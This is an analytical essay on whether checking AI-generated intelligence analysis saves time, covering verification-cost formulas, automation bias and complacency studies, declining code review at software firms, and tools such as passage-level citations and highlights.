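This makes it harder to assess SCSP's advice to managers to stop judging the models of 2024 and bet on those of three to five years later. Better models mainly reduce p. An agency that still checked every claim would gain little from them, so the bet succeeds only if checking becomes faster or people do less of it. SCSP seems to expect people to check less, since it says the review process has a lot of human redundancy and could probably be made more efficient. techUK instead asks for models that reliably give verifiable sources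 and explain their conclusions, which would reduce v.

The formula also assumes that the model writes the same 40 claims the analyst would have written, but models can easily write more. With a 5% error rate and four minutes per check, a draft of 53 claims takes longer to verify than the analyst would have taken to write 40 claims of his own. He can delete the extra claims, but has to read them first.

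### Evidence that the model left out

The formula counts the claims in the output, so it doesn't include the time needed to find evidence the output left out. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Military Intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2024) contains an example from deepCOM, an experimental tool that searches, tags and summarises reports. The researchers worked on it with the German start-up Aleph Alpha. It summarises mostly by deleting parts of sentences, because other settings added too much from the model's training data. One news item said that an air strike on Khan Shaykhun, a small rebel-held town in Syria, had released an unidentified gas at about seven on a Tuesday morning. The summary said only that an air strike on the town had released an unidentified gas.

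The summary left out the words "rebel-held", even though one of the questions in the researchers' experiment was who controlled the area at the time. A checker would still pass the summary, because every word in it is faithful to the source.

Finding such an omission means rereading the sources. If the brigade summary draws on twelve reports and each takes five minutes to read, this adds an hour and brings the total from 187 to 247 minutes, slightly more than working by hand. The analyst would recover some of that hour, because someone who has just read the reports can check claims against them faster. If that cut v from four minutes to three, the total would be 207 minutes, and the model would still save about half an hour. But by then the analyst has read every report, and the model has saved him some searching and typing.

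It would be unfair to hold only the model to this standard, because analysts leave out evidence too. SCSP notes that collating and weighing evidence by hand makes them more likely to miss a key piece. Rereading everything is a nuisance when there are twelve reports, but neither the analyst nor the checker could read twelve thousand, so the sensible comparison is then between two incomplete searches.

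### Which tasks are cheap to check

The ratio of v to m varies widely between the tasks analysts give models. The table ranks common tasks from quickest to slowest to check. The order is an estimate based on what a checker must do, because nobody has published measured times for these tasks.

| Task | What the checker has to do | Cost compared with doing it by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a document or passage on a question | Open it and see whether it is relevant | Very low |
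| Suggesting objections to a draft | Judge each objection | Low |
| Editing the analyst's own prose | Compare the changes with the original | Low |
| Extracting names, dates and unit numbers from one report | Compare each entry with the report | Moderate |
| Summarising one long report | Verify each statement, then reread the report for omissions | Moderate to high |
| Translating an intercept | Have a linguist listen to it again | High |
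| Drafting a judgement from many reports | Read the reports and reason through the question | About the same, or higher |

The first three are easy to check because the checker sees everything he needs. But if the model finds no document or raises no objection, confirming that none exists takes as much work as it would without the model.

In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff says that AI is well suited to translation and filtering large datasets, and that using it for these tasks makes analysts more efficient. AI probably does make the tasks themselves more efficient, but its output is hard to check. Checking a translation still takes a linguist's time, and anything the filter wrongly rejects is buried in more material than anyone can read. Agencies accept these tools because most of the material would otherwise go unread, so they have in effect already given up full verification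 for these tasks.

*All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) distinguishes AI-generated outputs from AI-facilitated ones, which come from tasks that analysts could do themselves but the machine does more consistently or efficiently. This distinction helps to explain why some outputs in the table take so much more work to check than others. An analyst who could have made the table of unit numbers knows what a correct one looks like. A result he could not have produced is harder to check, because he may have no independent way to reach it.

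Checking is harder when an analyst hands over a whole analysis at once. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) notes a "much bigger demand for verification" when people pass an entire data analysis to a model, compared with checking their own work in ordinary software. Someone who works step by step sees each intermediate result. If the model returns only the conclusion that a brigade will move, the checker must first reconstruct the steps, including the choice of which reports to trust.

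### What experiments with analysts have measured

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines "uplift" as the change in human capability or performance due to having access to AI. Uplift is the right thing to measure, but a positive result does not show that checking every output is worth the effort. If the people with AI finish early because they checked nothing, the study will still record an uplift in speed.

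Nitzl and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 29 soldiers, which they believed was the first empirical test of AI's value in intelligence analysis. The soldiers had to brief a commander on the 2017 sarin attack in Khan Shaykhun, using 50 news articles in deepCOM, some from French, Russian, Arabic and Persian news sites. All the articles contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", but only about a third were directly useful. Another third mentioned the attack in passing, and the rest were unrelated to it. Fourteen soldiers had AI search, summaries and automatic tagging of names and places. The other fifteen had keyword search and the first words of each paragraph.

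Each participant had 30 minutes to answer factual questions, citing at least one source for each answer, and then judge how likely various statements were. The researchers compared the participants' work with that of seven experienced military analysts, who used the version without AI and had no time limit.

The soldiers with AI produced clearly better assessments but were no more confident in them. The tools were less useful for ambiguous and contradictory information. This is a serious limitation here, because governments disagreed about whether Syrian aircraft had dropped the sarin or had bombed a rebel store of it. The sample was also small, and the participants were soldiers aged 20 to 33, so the study did not test the managers' view that AI would not help experts.

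The experiment supports the case for AI when time is short. The experts took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average, more than seven times as long as the soldiers had. Each soldier had 30 minutes for 50 articles, or 36 seconds per article, so neither group of soldiers could read everything, let alone verify it. A commander who needs an answer in half an hour cannot wait nearly four hours for a manual report, so the AI only has to do better than a hurried search by hand. But because the soldiers' time was fixed, the experiment measured gains in quality and cannot show how much time AI saves once someone has checked its output in full.

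*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026), a more recent pilot, tested analysts working without AI. Four image analysts from the Brazilian air force answered ten questions on doctrine using only the manual and recorded their own times. They also wrote a reconnaissance report on a target by hand and rated how demanding it was. The plan leaves the stage in which analysts work with the AI to a future study, so the pilot provides some evidence about m, from four people, and none yet about v.

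*Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence* (Kruus, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) announces a "preliminary uplift study" of models that do strategic analysis. The researchers expect such models to combine satellite imagery, phone-location traces, social media and documents in one system that people can query. The abstract gives no results for speed, accuracy or checking time, so it does not show whether the system would save analysts time or effort. Its answers would also be hard to check, since verifying just one might require both an imagery specialist and someone who can interpret phone records.

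### What happened to checking when AI sped up programming

Software companies have more data because they record who wrote each change to a program and who reviewed it. A programmer submits a change as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reads before it becomes part of the program. A pull request is similar to an analyst's draft waiting for review.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer roughly doubled, but the researchers' main estimate of the increase associated with AI is smaller, about 1.5 times. They can't be sure of the exact size because developers chose when to start using the tools.

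Reviewing did not keep up. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

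The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The company kept up by letting some work bypass its reviewers.

Some evidence also suggests that AI-written code changes take longer to review. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to acceptance. That time includes waiting, so reviewers did not necessarily work 20% longer. The AI-written changes may also have been more complex in ways the researchers could not observe.

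A supporter of the tools can point out that the share of changes developers later had to undo did not rise, which suggests that much of the lost reviewing had been catching little. He and colleagues accept this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects, as well as problems that build up slowly. The result is also less reassuring for intelligence, because faulty software often crashes or fails a test, while a false claim about the brigade's fuel can sit in the files for years, where other analysts may cite it.

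Records from public software projects suggest a similar decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for those with signs of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap vanished when the study weighted results by contributor, so a few prolific accounts may explain it. Among the heavily automated contributors that the study calls fleet operators, the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the tools came into use, and later fell below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people together with AI closed without explicit review. Developers who did not own the code had these pull requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than the project's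 core members did.

At the company, too, AI-written changes were as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. Review declined for everything in the queue. If the same happens at intelligence agencies, a large increase in machine-written drafts could reduce review of the reports that analysts write themselves.

Studies differ on how much time AI saves programmers, and the time model suggests a reason. He and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which developers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56% faster with AI, and a 2025 field study by Becker and others in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with it. An expert can change a familiar program quickly, so m is low, and checking the AI's version may take nearly as long. The company's results fit this explanation. Starting to use AI was associated with about 44% more output in newer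 collections of code but only 12% more in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. An analyst who has followed the brigade for ten years may likewise gain less from a model than a newly assigned colleague, who is also worse at checking its output.

### Leads, and material that nobody would have read

Some outputs are only leads, suggestions about where to look, but the argument that AI is unusable treats every output as a claim that will go into a report. Suppose the model suggests that a warehouse near the border holds the brigade's spare missiles, and the analyst can check existing imagery of the place in ten minutes. If one such lead in ten is good, he spends about 100 minutes checking for each good one. If he would need three hours to find such a warehouse unaided, the tool saves him 80 minutes. It would break even with one good lead in eighteen.

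This works because the follow-up is quick and gives a clear answer. If the only way to test the lead is to have a case officer question a source inside the brigade, each false lead may waste weeks and endanger the source. It also works only while the output is used as a lead. If someone pastes the sentence about the warehouse into a draft, it becomes a claim and needs the same checking as any other.

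AI can also be used on material that nobody would otherwise have read. The Defense Intelligence Agency hopes to sift tens of millions of items this way, and British officials think along similar lines. *AI and Strategic Decision Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a later Turing Institute report, examines what must be in place for leaders to use AI-enriched intelligence wisely. The director of GCHQ and the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which oversees British assessments, both signed its foreword and welcomed its work on adapting the system to AI. This suggests they did not read the institute's earlier work as concluding that the models were useless.

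When nobody would have read the material otherwise, using a model saves no reading time. Suppose a model reads 100,000 items from the local press and returns 30 that mention military traffic near the depot. Checking them at four minutes each adds two hours to the analyst's work. But he may also learn something he would not have known, such as that a bakery in the border town has a new contract to feed 600 soldiers. Measuring only the time saved leaves out this benefit.

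Dover writes in *The impact of large language models on intelligence* that the analyst's role is changing to finding where the machine is wrong. An analyst can manage that for the 30 items returned. But if he then writes that the local press contains no other signs of movement, he is making a claim about the remaining 99,970 items, none of which he has read.

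## Why people miss the machine's errors

The time savings calculated so far assumed that an analyst who checks a wrong claim always notices that it is wrong. The catch rate, d, is the share of wrong claims that a checker finds. A wrong claim that he misses is a surviving error, and the share of all claims that are still wrong after checking is

p(1 − d)

Suppose 1% of the claims in the brigade report are wrong. An analyst checks all of them against their sources and finds 80% of the errors, which leaves 0.2% of claims wrong. If errors are independent, a report of 40 claims still has about an 8% chance (1 − 0.998^40) of containing at least one error, compared with 33% without checking. To reduce that chance to 1%, the analyst would have to find 97.5% of the errors.

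The 80% figure is only an illustration. Most measurements of how often people miss things come from simulated cockpits, medical images and baggage scans, and they point to three separate reasons why a conscientious checker misses errors. All three may have a stronger effect as the machine improves.

### Attention moves to other work

Automation complacency means monitoring a machine less closely than its reliability warrants, usually because it has worked well so far. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss a machine's failures. Forty people operated a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while a program watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants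 were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the program missed.

The researchers either kept the program's detection rate constant, at a high or a low level, or switched it between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people caught far fewer of the program's failures when the rate was constant. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently in both conditions, so the failures were easy enough to see. People missed them because they were busy steering and managing fuel.

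If an analyst has two other reports due by evening and the model's first 60 claims all match their sources, he will probably read the next 60 faster.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. Both occur when people have several tasks at once, and they affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice or training does not eliminate either, so an agency is unlikely to solve the problem by reminding analysts to be careful.

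### Advice takes the place of evidence

Automation bias means giving a machine's advice more weight than it deserves. Unlike a complacent analyst, who hardly looks at the source, an analyst with this bias may look at it and still side with the machine.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task, some with only gauges and others with gauges and a computer that monitored them and recommended actions. The gauges were always right, and the computer usually was. When the computer failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only gauges. The students with the computer also often followed its wrong recommendations, even though the gauges showed something else.

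Researchers distinguish errors of omission, in which a person misses something the machine left out, from errors of commission, in which a person accepts a false claim in the machine's output. For example, a summary might say the 12th Brigade has orders to move when the cited report says the 21st. An analyst who opens the report expecting to read "12th" may pass the claim, which is an error of commission. If the summary leaves out the exercise that the brigade holds every May, and the analyst doesn't think to ask about exercises, he makes an error of omission.

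Researchers differ on where automation bias ends and complacency begins. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, attributes only the effects of wrong advice to automation bias and treats a failure to notice missing advice as complacency. Figures for "automation bias" from different studies may therefore cover different mistakes.

Omissions are a particular problem in summaries, because checking every sentence doesn't reveal evidence that was left out. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) proposes a theory about engineers who review AI-written safety analyses. They put off searching for what the machine missed because the search is open-ended and may turn up nothing, while checking what it wrote is a limited task with visible progress. Siddique guesses, without measurements, that reviewers spend 60 to 70% of their effort on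 checking.

The theory includes three other effects. The machine's categories shape what the reviewer thinks of, so a summary organised under "fuel" and "radio traffic" makes him less likely to ask about spare parts. If he finds something that isn't in the summary, he may doubt himself and drop it. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the review. All four effects are plausible in intelligence work but not established there.

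### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss things because those things are rare, even when no machine is advising them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched displays for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of displays or fewer. It also gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity alone doesn't explain those two rates, because tumours and hidden weapons are also hard to see. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found that rarity increases misses among trained radiologists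 and airport screeners, and among drivers looking for hazards.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 members of the public who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering. Caring about the result helps only to a limited extent. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that when experimenters offered rewards for some targets and made others more common, frequency affected the search more than reward did.

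People are most likely to miss targets that are vaguely defined. *How did I miss that?* describes experiments in which people searched simultaneously for specific objects and for anything in a broader category, a task meant to imitate that of a radiologist who is looking for one disease and overlooks signs of another. When the category targets were the rarer kind, people missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the specific objects. An analyst checking the brigade report has a similar task, because a wrong unit number is a specific fault, while "anything the sources don't quite support" is a broad category that can take many forms.

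All of these tests involved looking at pictures, and the results may not apply to text. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that older research on vigilance used signals that appeared briefly and vanished, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until he moves on. An analyst's sources stay on the screen too, so in this respect his task is closer to reading an X-ray than to the flight simulator. He also has to deliberately compare each claim with its source, which may keep him more alert than scanning a picture would. But at an error rate of 1%, only one claim is wrong in every two and a half reports of 40 claims, and his mind can wander while he reads the others.

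### Whether a more accurate model leaves fewer errors

Halving the model's error rate, p, would halve the errors left in the finished report only if the catch rate, d, stayed at 80%. There is good reason to think that d falls as p falls. The rarity effect is one reason. A review by Lyell and Coiera also found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. As a model improves, its obvious mistakes may also disappear first, leaving the checker with the subtle ones.

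The table shows how much this matters. The catch rates are assumptions, and errors are independent.

| Error rate (p) | Catch rate (d) | Surviving error rate | Reports of 40 claims with a surviving error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 33% |
| 1% | 80% | 0.2% | 8% |
| 1% | 60% | 0.4% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 40% | 0.06% | 2% |

By a rough estimate, a more accurate model leaves far fewer errors after checking, even though people miss a larger share of them. Suppose people check 10,000 claims and miss errors as often as Wolfe's participants missed targets. If half of the claims are wrong, they miss 7% of the 5,000 errors, leaving 350. If 1% are wrong, they miss 30% of the 100 errors, leaving 30. The benefit is smaller than the model's accuracy suggests, because only seven errors would remain if people still missed 7%.

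A more accurate model would leave more undetected errors only if people's miss rate rose by a larger factor than the model's error rate fell. In Wolfe's experiment, the miss rate rose only about fourfold when targets became 50 times less frequent. If the miss rate rises by the same factor each time the frequency halves, that factor is about 1.3. Halving the model's error rate would then cut undetected errors by about 35% instead of 50%.

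A more accurate model can lead to more errors in finished reports if analysts stop checking some of its claims. Suppose a model has a 5% error rate, and an analyst checks all 40 claims in each report and finds 90% of the errors. On average, 0.2 errors remain per report. The agency then buys a model with a 1% error rate, and the analyst, with good reason to trust it more, checks only the ten claims that the judgement rests on. Even if he still finds 90% of the errors in those ten, an average of 0.31 errors remain per report, about 50% more than before. Nearly all of them are in the 30 claims he no longer checks.

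He may still have made the right choice, because the remaining errors are mostly in claims that matter less. But it could cause problems if a colleague later takes one of those 30 claims from the files and bases a different judgement on it, assuming somebody checked it. People do cut back on checking, as reviewers did at the software company that adopted AI.

### Who follows wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on AI advice in a military setting. It involved 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds they did ten real ones, each with seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft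 whose features were partly or completely hidden.

In most rounds, participants gave an answer and then received advice that supposedly came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether its advice was right. After seeing the advice, participants changed their answer 23% of the time.

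Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, and the results fit this. The predicted rate of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. The last figure is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The advice was often right, so switching wasn't necessarily a mistake. Better evidence that knowledge helps comes from people who had done badly during practice. When they switched, those who knew little about AI got the right answer about half the time, and those who knew most got it nearly 70% of the time.

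In the experiment, people were also about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined less time with worse visibility, so the effect of time pressure alone is unclear. Accepting help with an aircraft that is hard to see is also sensible. The flight simulator study is stronger evidence that workload matters, because people monitored well until they had other tasks to do. Soldiers choosing targets at the pace of the Iran campaign face both time pressure and a heavy workload.

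The earlier survey tested members of the general public, who don't check intelligence. For a second experiment, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could confirm the right answer for themselves.

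| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% of trials | 9.0% of trials |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% of trials | 45.1% of trials |

The percentages in the first row are low for both groups partly because they are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was correct. Kahn and colleagues also analyzed separately the trials with wrong advice, which participants could have refuted by looking for themselves. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, they predicted that cadets would accept the wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2% of the time.

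Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI explains the cadets' advantage, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. However, in the adjusted comparison, a person's background in AI did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice, so the cadets' AI classes may not be what protects them. The cadets paid more attention than the public to what the experimenters said about testing. They switched in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser was extensively tested and 4.6% when told it was still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

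The experiment measured only errors of commission. Participants always saw the aircraft and answered before they received advice, so the results do not show whether a cadet would notice that a summary had left something out. An analyst who reads the model's answer first may also be easier to mislead than one who has already committed to an answer.

### What changes when the machine writes text

A friend-or-foe recommendation is much simpler than a page of prose with references. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear how far research on older tools applies to generative AI. This is partly because language models make errors where people don't expect them. A model can miscount the letters in a word and then competently summarise a huge document. A person who makes a silly mistake usually deserves less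 trust on harder questions, but the same may not be true of a model.

Anthis and colleagues tested how people react to such mistakes. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned them 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

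If the tool kept failing at the same rate, using it would be worth 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five. Bids fell by only six cents, so people noticed the errors but adjusted much less than the 20-cent drop in value justified. The comparison isn't exact, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted that they could.

Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce people's willingness to use the tool significantly more than errors on hard ones, though Anthis and colleagues had expected them to. If analysts react the same way, seeing a model misspell a well-known town will not make them much more suspicious of its account of the brigade's orders. However, the experiment did not ask anyone to find errors in the tool's work.

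Siddique cites an experiment closer to office work, in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 consultants tasks to do with or without AI. On tasks beyond the model's abilities, consultants who used it did worse by 19 percentage points. The experiment dates from 2023, and current models could probably do some of the tasks that model couldn't. The consultants also had difficulty recognising when a task was beyond the model, and that problem may be harder to overcome, because the output has no label showing whether the task is within the model's abilities.

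### How far laboratory results apply

One objection to most of this evidence is that the participants had little reason to care. Students lost nothing by missing a simulated malfunction, but an analyst who misses a false claim may damage his career or get people killed. The aircraft test also allowed only seven or ten seconds for each decision, while an analyst can usually take several minutes and open the source.

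Laboratory experiments may also overstate how well people catch errors. In the aircraft experiments, half of the advice was wrong, far more than any agency would accept from a model. Participants who saw bad advice that often had good reason to stay alert, but an analyst whose model is right 99 times out of 100 doesn't get such frequent reminders. Studies of radiologists and airport screeners also show that professionals miss rare targets in work where mistakes matter, although the effect may differ in size from the one measured in the laboratory.

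A different objection is that checking less may be reasonable. Suppose each check takes four minutes and the analyst catches 80% of errors. If 5% of the items he checks are wrong, he spends 100 minutes checking for each error he finds. At an error rate of 1% he spends more than eight hours, and at 0.1% about two working weeks. If the likely error is a wrong date in a background paper, he should probably spend the time on something else. A missed error therefore doesn't prove that he was complacent. Someone who makes that charge has to show that he checked less than the model's reliability and the stakes warranted.

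This is a fair criticism of the word, and it probably explains some of the behaviour, but not all of it. In the 1993 experiment, some of the programs with constant reliability were consistently poor, and people had good reason to watch those closely. Even when skipping checks is a reasonable decision, it doesn't help a commander who believes that somebody made them.

### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring a machine that is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion or under-reliance. Anthis and colleagues cite an experiment by Dietvorst and others in which people abandoned simple forecasting tools after seeing them make even minor mistakes, and judged the tools more harshly than human advisers who made mistakes.

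In the West Point experiment, both cadets and members of the public rejected correct advice much more often than they followed wrong advice. The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to accept wrong advice, but no more likely to accept correct advice. Kahn and colleagues add that people who kept their own answer may have been confident in it rather than distrustful of the AI, though the decision is the same either way. They cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting a computer system's correct identification of it.

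The formula p(1 − d) omits this mistake because it counts only the wrong claims that the checker passes. A suspicious checker can also change correct claims into wrong ones. With p at 1% and d at 80%, 0.2% of claims survive as errors. If the checker also wrongly changes one in 200 of the correct claims, that adds errors to about 0.5% of claims. The total is then about 0.7%, and a less suspicious colleague could have left fewer errors. Urging analysts to be more sceptical could therefore raise the catch rate and still produce less accurate reports. Under-reliance can also keep correct information out of a report entirely, as when an analyst who saw the model get two village names wrong last week dismisses its warning that a brigade has left its depot.

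### Loss of skill

An analyst can check a model's work only as well as he understands the task. If he stops doing the work by hand, the share of errors he catches, d, may fall even though neither the model nor the reports have changed. If 1% of the model's claims are wrong, a fall in d from 80% to 60% would raise the share of 40-claim reports with at least one missed error from 8% to 15%.

Direct evidence about intelligence analysts is lacking, so this argument relies on evidence from other fields. Aviation researchers have long counted the decay of manual skills among the drawbacks of automation, and doctors are now debating whether AI is eroding clinical competence. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest how lost skill might affect checking. Participants who got none of the practice rounds right changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with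 perfect scores. If skill works the same way in intelligence work, analysts who lose it will rely on the model more as they become less able to judge it. This inference is tentative, because Kahn and colleagues found no link between practice scores and accepting wrong advice in their smaller sample.

New analysts are a greater worry than experienced ones. An analyst who followed the brigade for ten years before the model arrived will remember that the brigade takes on extra fuel every May. He learned that by reading hundreds of dull reports, making predictions and finding out when he was wrong. Siddique argues that engineers also develop judgement by seeing how their predictions turn out. A recruit who has only ever corrected machine-written summaries gets less of that practice, and the agency may not notice for years because the veterans will still catch the errors.

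Losing some skills may not matter. Few analysts now need to search a card index, and a generation that never learned how has not produced worse intelligence as a result. The skills that matter are those needed to check a model's output, such as reading a source closely and knowing what a brigade normally does. Analysts build these skills through tasks such as summarising a long file by hand, which are among the first that agencies are giving to the models.

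## Ways to make checking faster and more effective

Reminding analysts to be careful does little good, so an agency has to change the task to improve checking. It can make each check quicker (lower v), help the checker find more errors (raise d), or reduce the number of claims to check. Some methods improve one of these and make another worse. Most of the evidence comes from fields other than intelligence. Palmieri and colleagues reviewed 74 studies and found no complete verification process, meaning one that compares sources, traces claims to their origin and looks for deliberate deception.

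### Links to the exact passage

With passage-level citation, the system splits the draft into claims, finds the source sentences that bear on each one, and shows them beside the claim. An analyst who clicks on "a fuel convoy reached the depot on Tuesday" sees two sentences from the imagery report. An ordinary reference would leave him to find them in the report's six pages.

This mainly lowers v if the passages are short. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes a test in which eight people judged passages attached to a model's answers. They thought the system's short passages held the right amount of information 82% of the time, but found long ones hard to interpret.

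The method fails when the passage exists and is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with references on 130 research questions. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the facts in the claim only 39% of the time for the worst of these models, GPT-5 Mini, and 77% for the best, Claude Opus 4.5. An analyst who opens a few links just to see whether they look right can therefore miss pages that don't support the claims.

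Those support figures may be too low. Another model judged whether the sources supported the claims, and the researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of its judgements. When a passage ended with a reference, their software also applied it to every uncited sentence before it, though the reference may not have been meant to cover them all. Other tests give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the source supported the claim 78 to 94% of the time, but also reports that 3 to 13% of cited web addresses were fabricated. Palmieri and colleagues found only one open-source intelligence system with a measured hallucination rate, and its citation accuracy was 96%. It drew on a private collection, which is closer to an agency's files than the open web is.

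More searching made the references worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the cited page supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many passages. So when an analyst asks for the most thorough search, the references may need the most checking.

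Citations also affect people who never open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted an answer with one citation more than an answer with none, but five citations did not raise trust further. Random citations lowered trust, so at least some participants noticed what was cited.

*HoT* (2025) measured both speed and accuracy. In the study, 63 students judged whether a model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right, with at most two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. For some students, the model had highlighted the facts it used.

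| | With highlights | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Wrong answers caught | 55% | 72% |
| Right answers accepted | 84% | 79% |

In an hour, a student with highlights would judge about 76 answers and a student without them about 58. Both would catch about 21 wrong answers, because the student with highlights would miss a larger share. An analyst with more claims than he can check would therefore get through more per hour with highlights and still find about as many errors. But if he had only one report and enough time to check it properly, he would miss more errors with highlights than without them.

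A display organized around the source documents can reveal evidence that a summary left out, which links from claims to passages don't do. In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), two of whom work for the US Department of Defense, arrange the source documents as cards on a canvas. One of their layouts groups documents by subject and places each sentence of the summary near the documents that support it. If the reports on the brigade's May exercise formed a group with no summary sentence nearby, the analyst could see that the summary didn't cover them. This layout and a similar one improved accuracy and reduced workload compared with a plain list that had the same links, most clearly when people had to work out which documents mattered.

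Showing people what a model's answer omits doesn't guarantee that they will act on it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues, in *PaperTrail* (2026), gave 26 people in research jobs a tool that listed, in red, relevant claims from the source papers that the answer had left out. Participants trusted the model less than when they used an ordinary interface, but did not edit its drafts any differently. The list would also have been incomplete, since in tests against two existing sets of claims, the tool found 62% of one set and 88% of the other.

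### Explanations

A model can also explain its answer, in the hope that flaws in the explanation will help people spot a wrong answer. Most earlier experiments found that explanations don't stop people from following wrong advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that those explanations took about as much effort to check as the task itself, so people sensibly skipped them.

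In five studies, 731 people had to say which exit a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and sometimes highlighted the route to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall. Highlighting the route did not measurably reduce how often people accepted wrong suggestions in small and medium mazes. It did in the largest mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, though a line through a wall was still easy to spot. When the AI wrote the route as a list of steps ("left, left, up"), people accepted wrong suggestions as often as they did with no explanation. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the researchers paid more for correct answers.

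An explanation of this sort lowers v, so people check more often, which raises d. In *HoT*, highlights lowered d, probably because they showed the students which facts the model had used, whereas the highlight in the maze exposed the mistake. Those facts can all be genuine even when the conclusion is wrong. An intelligence judgement resembles the students' task more than the maze, because a bad argument has no error as visible as a path that goes through a wall.

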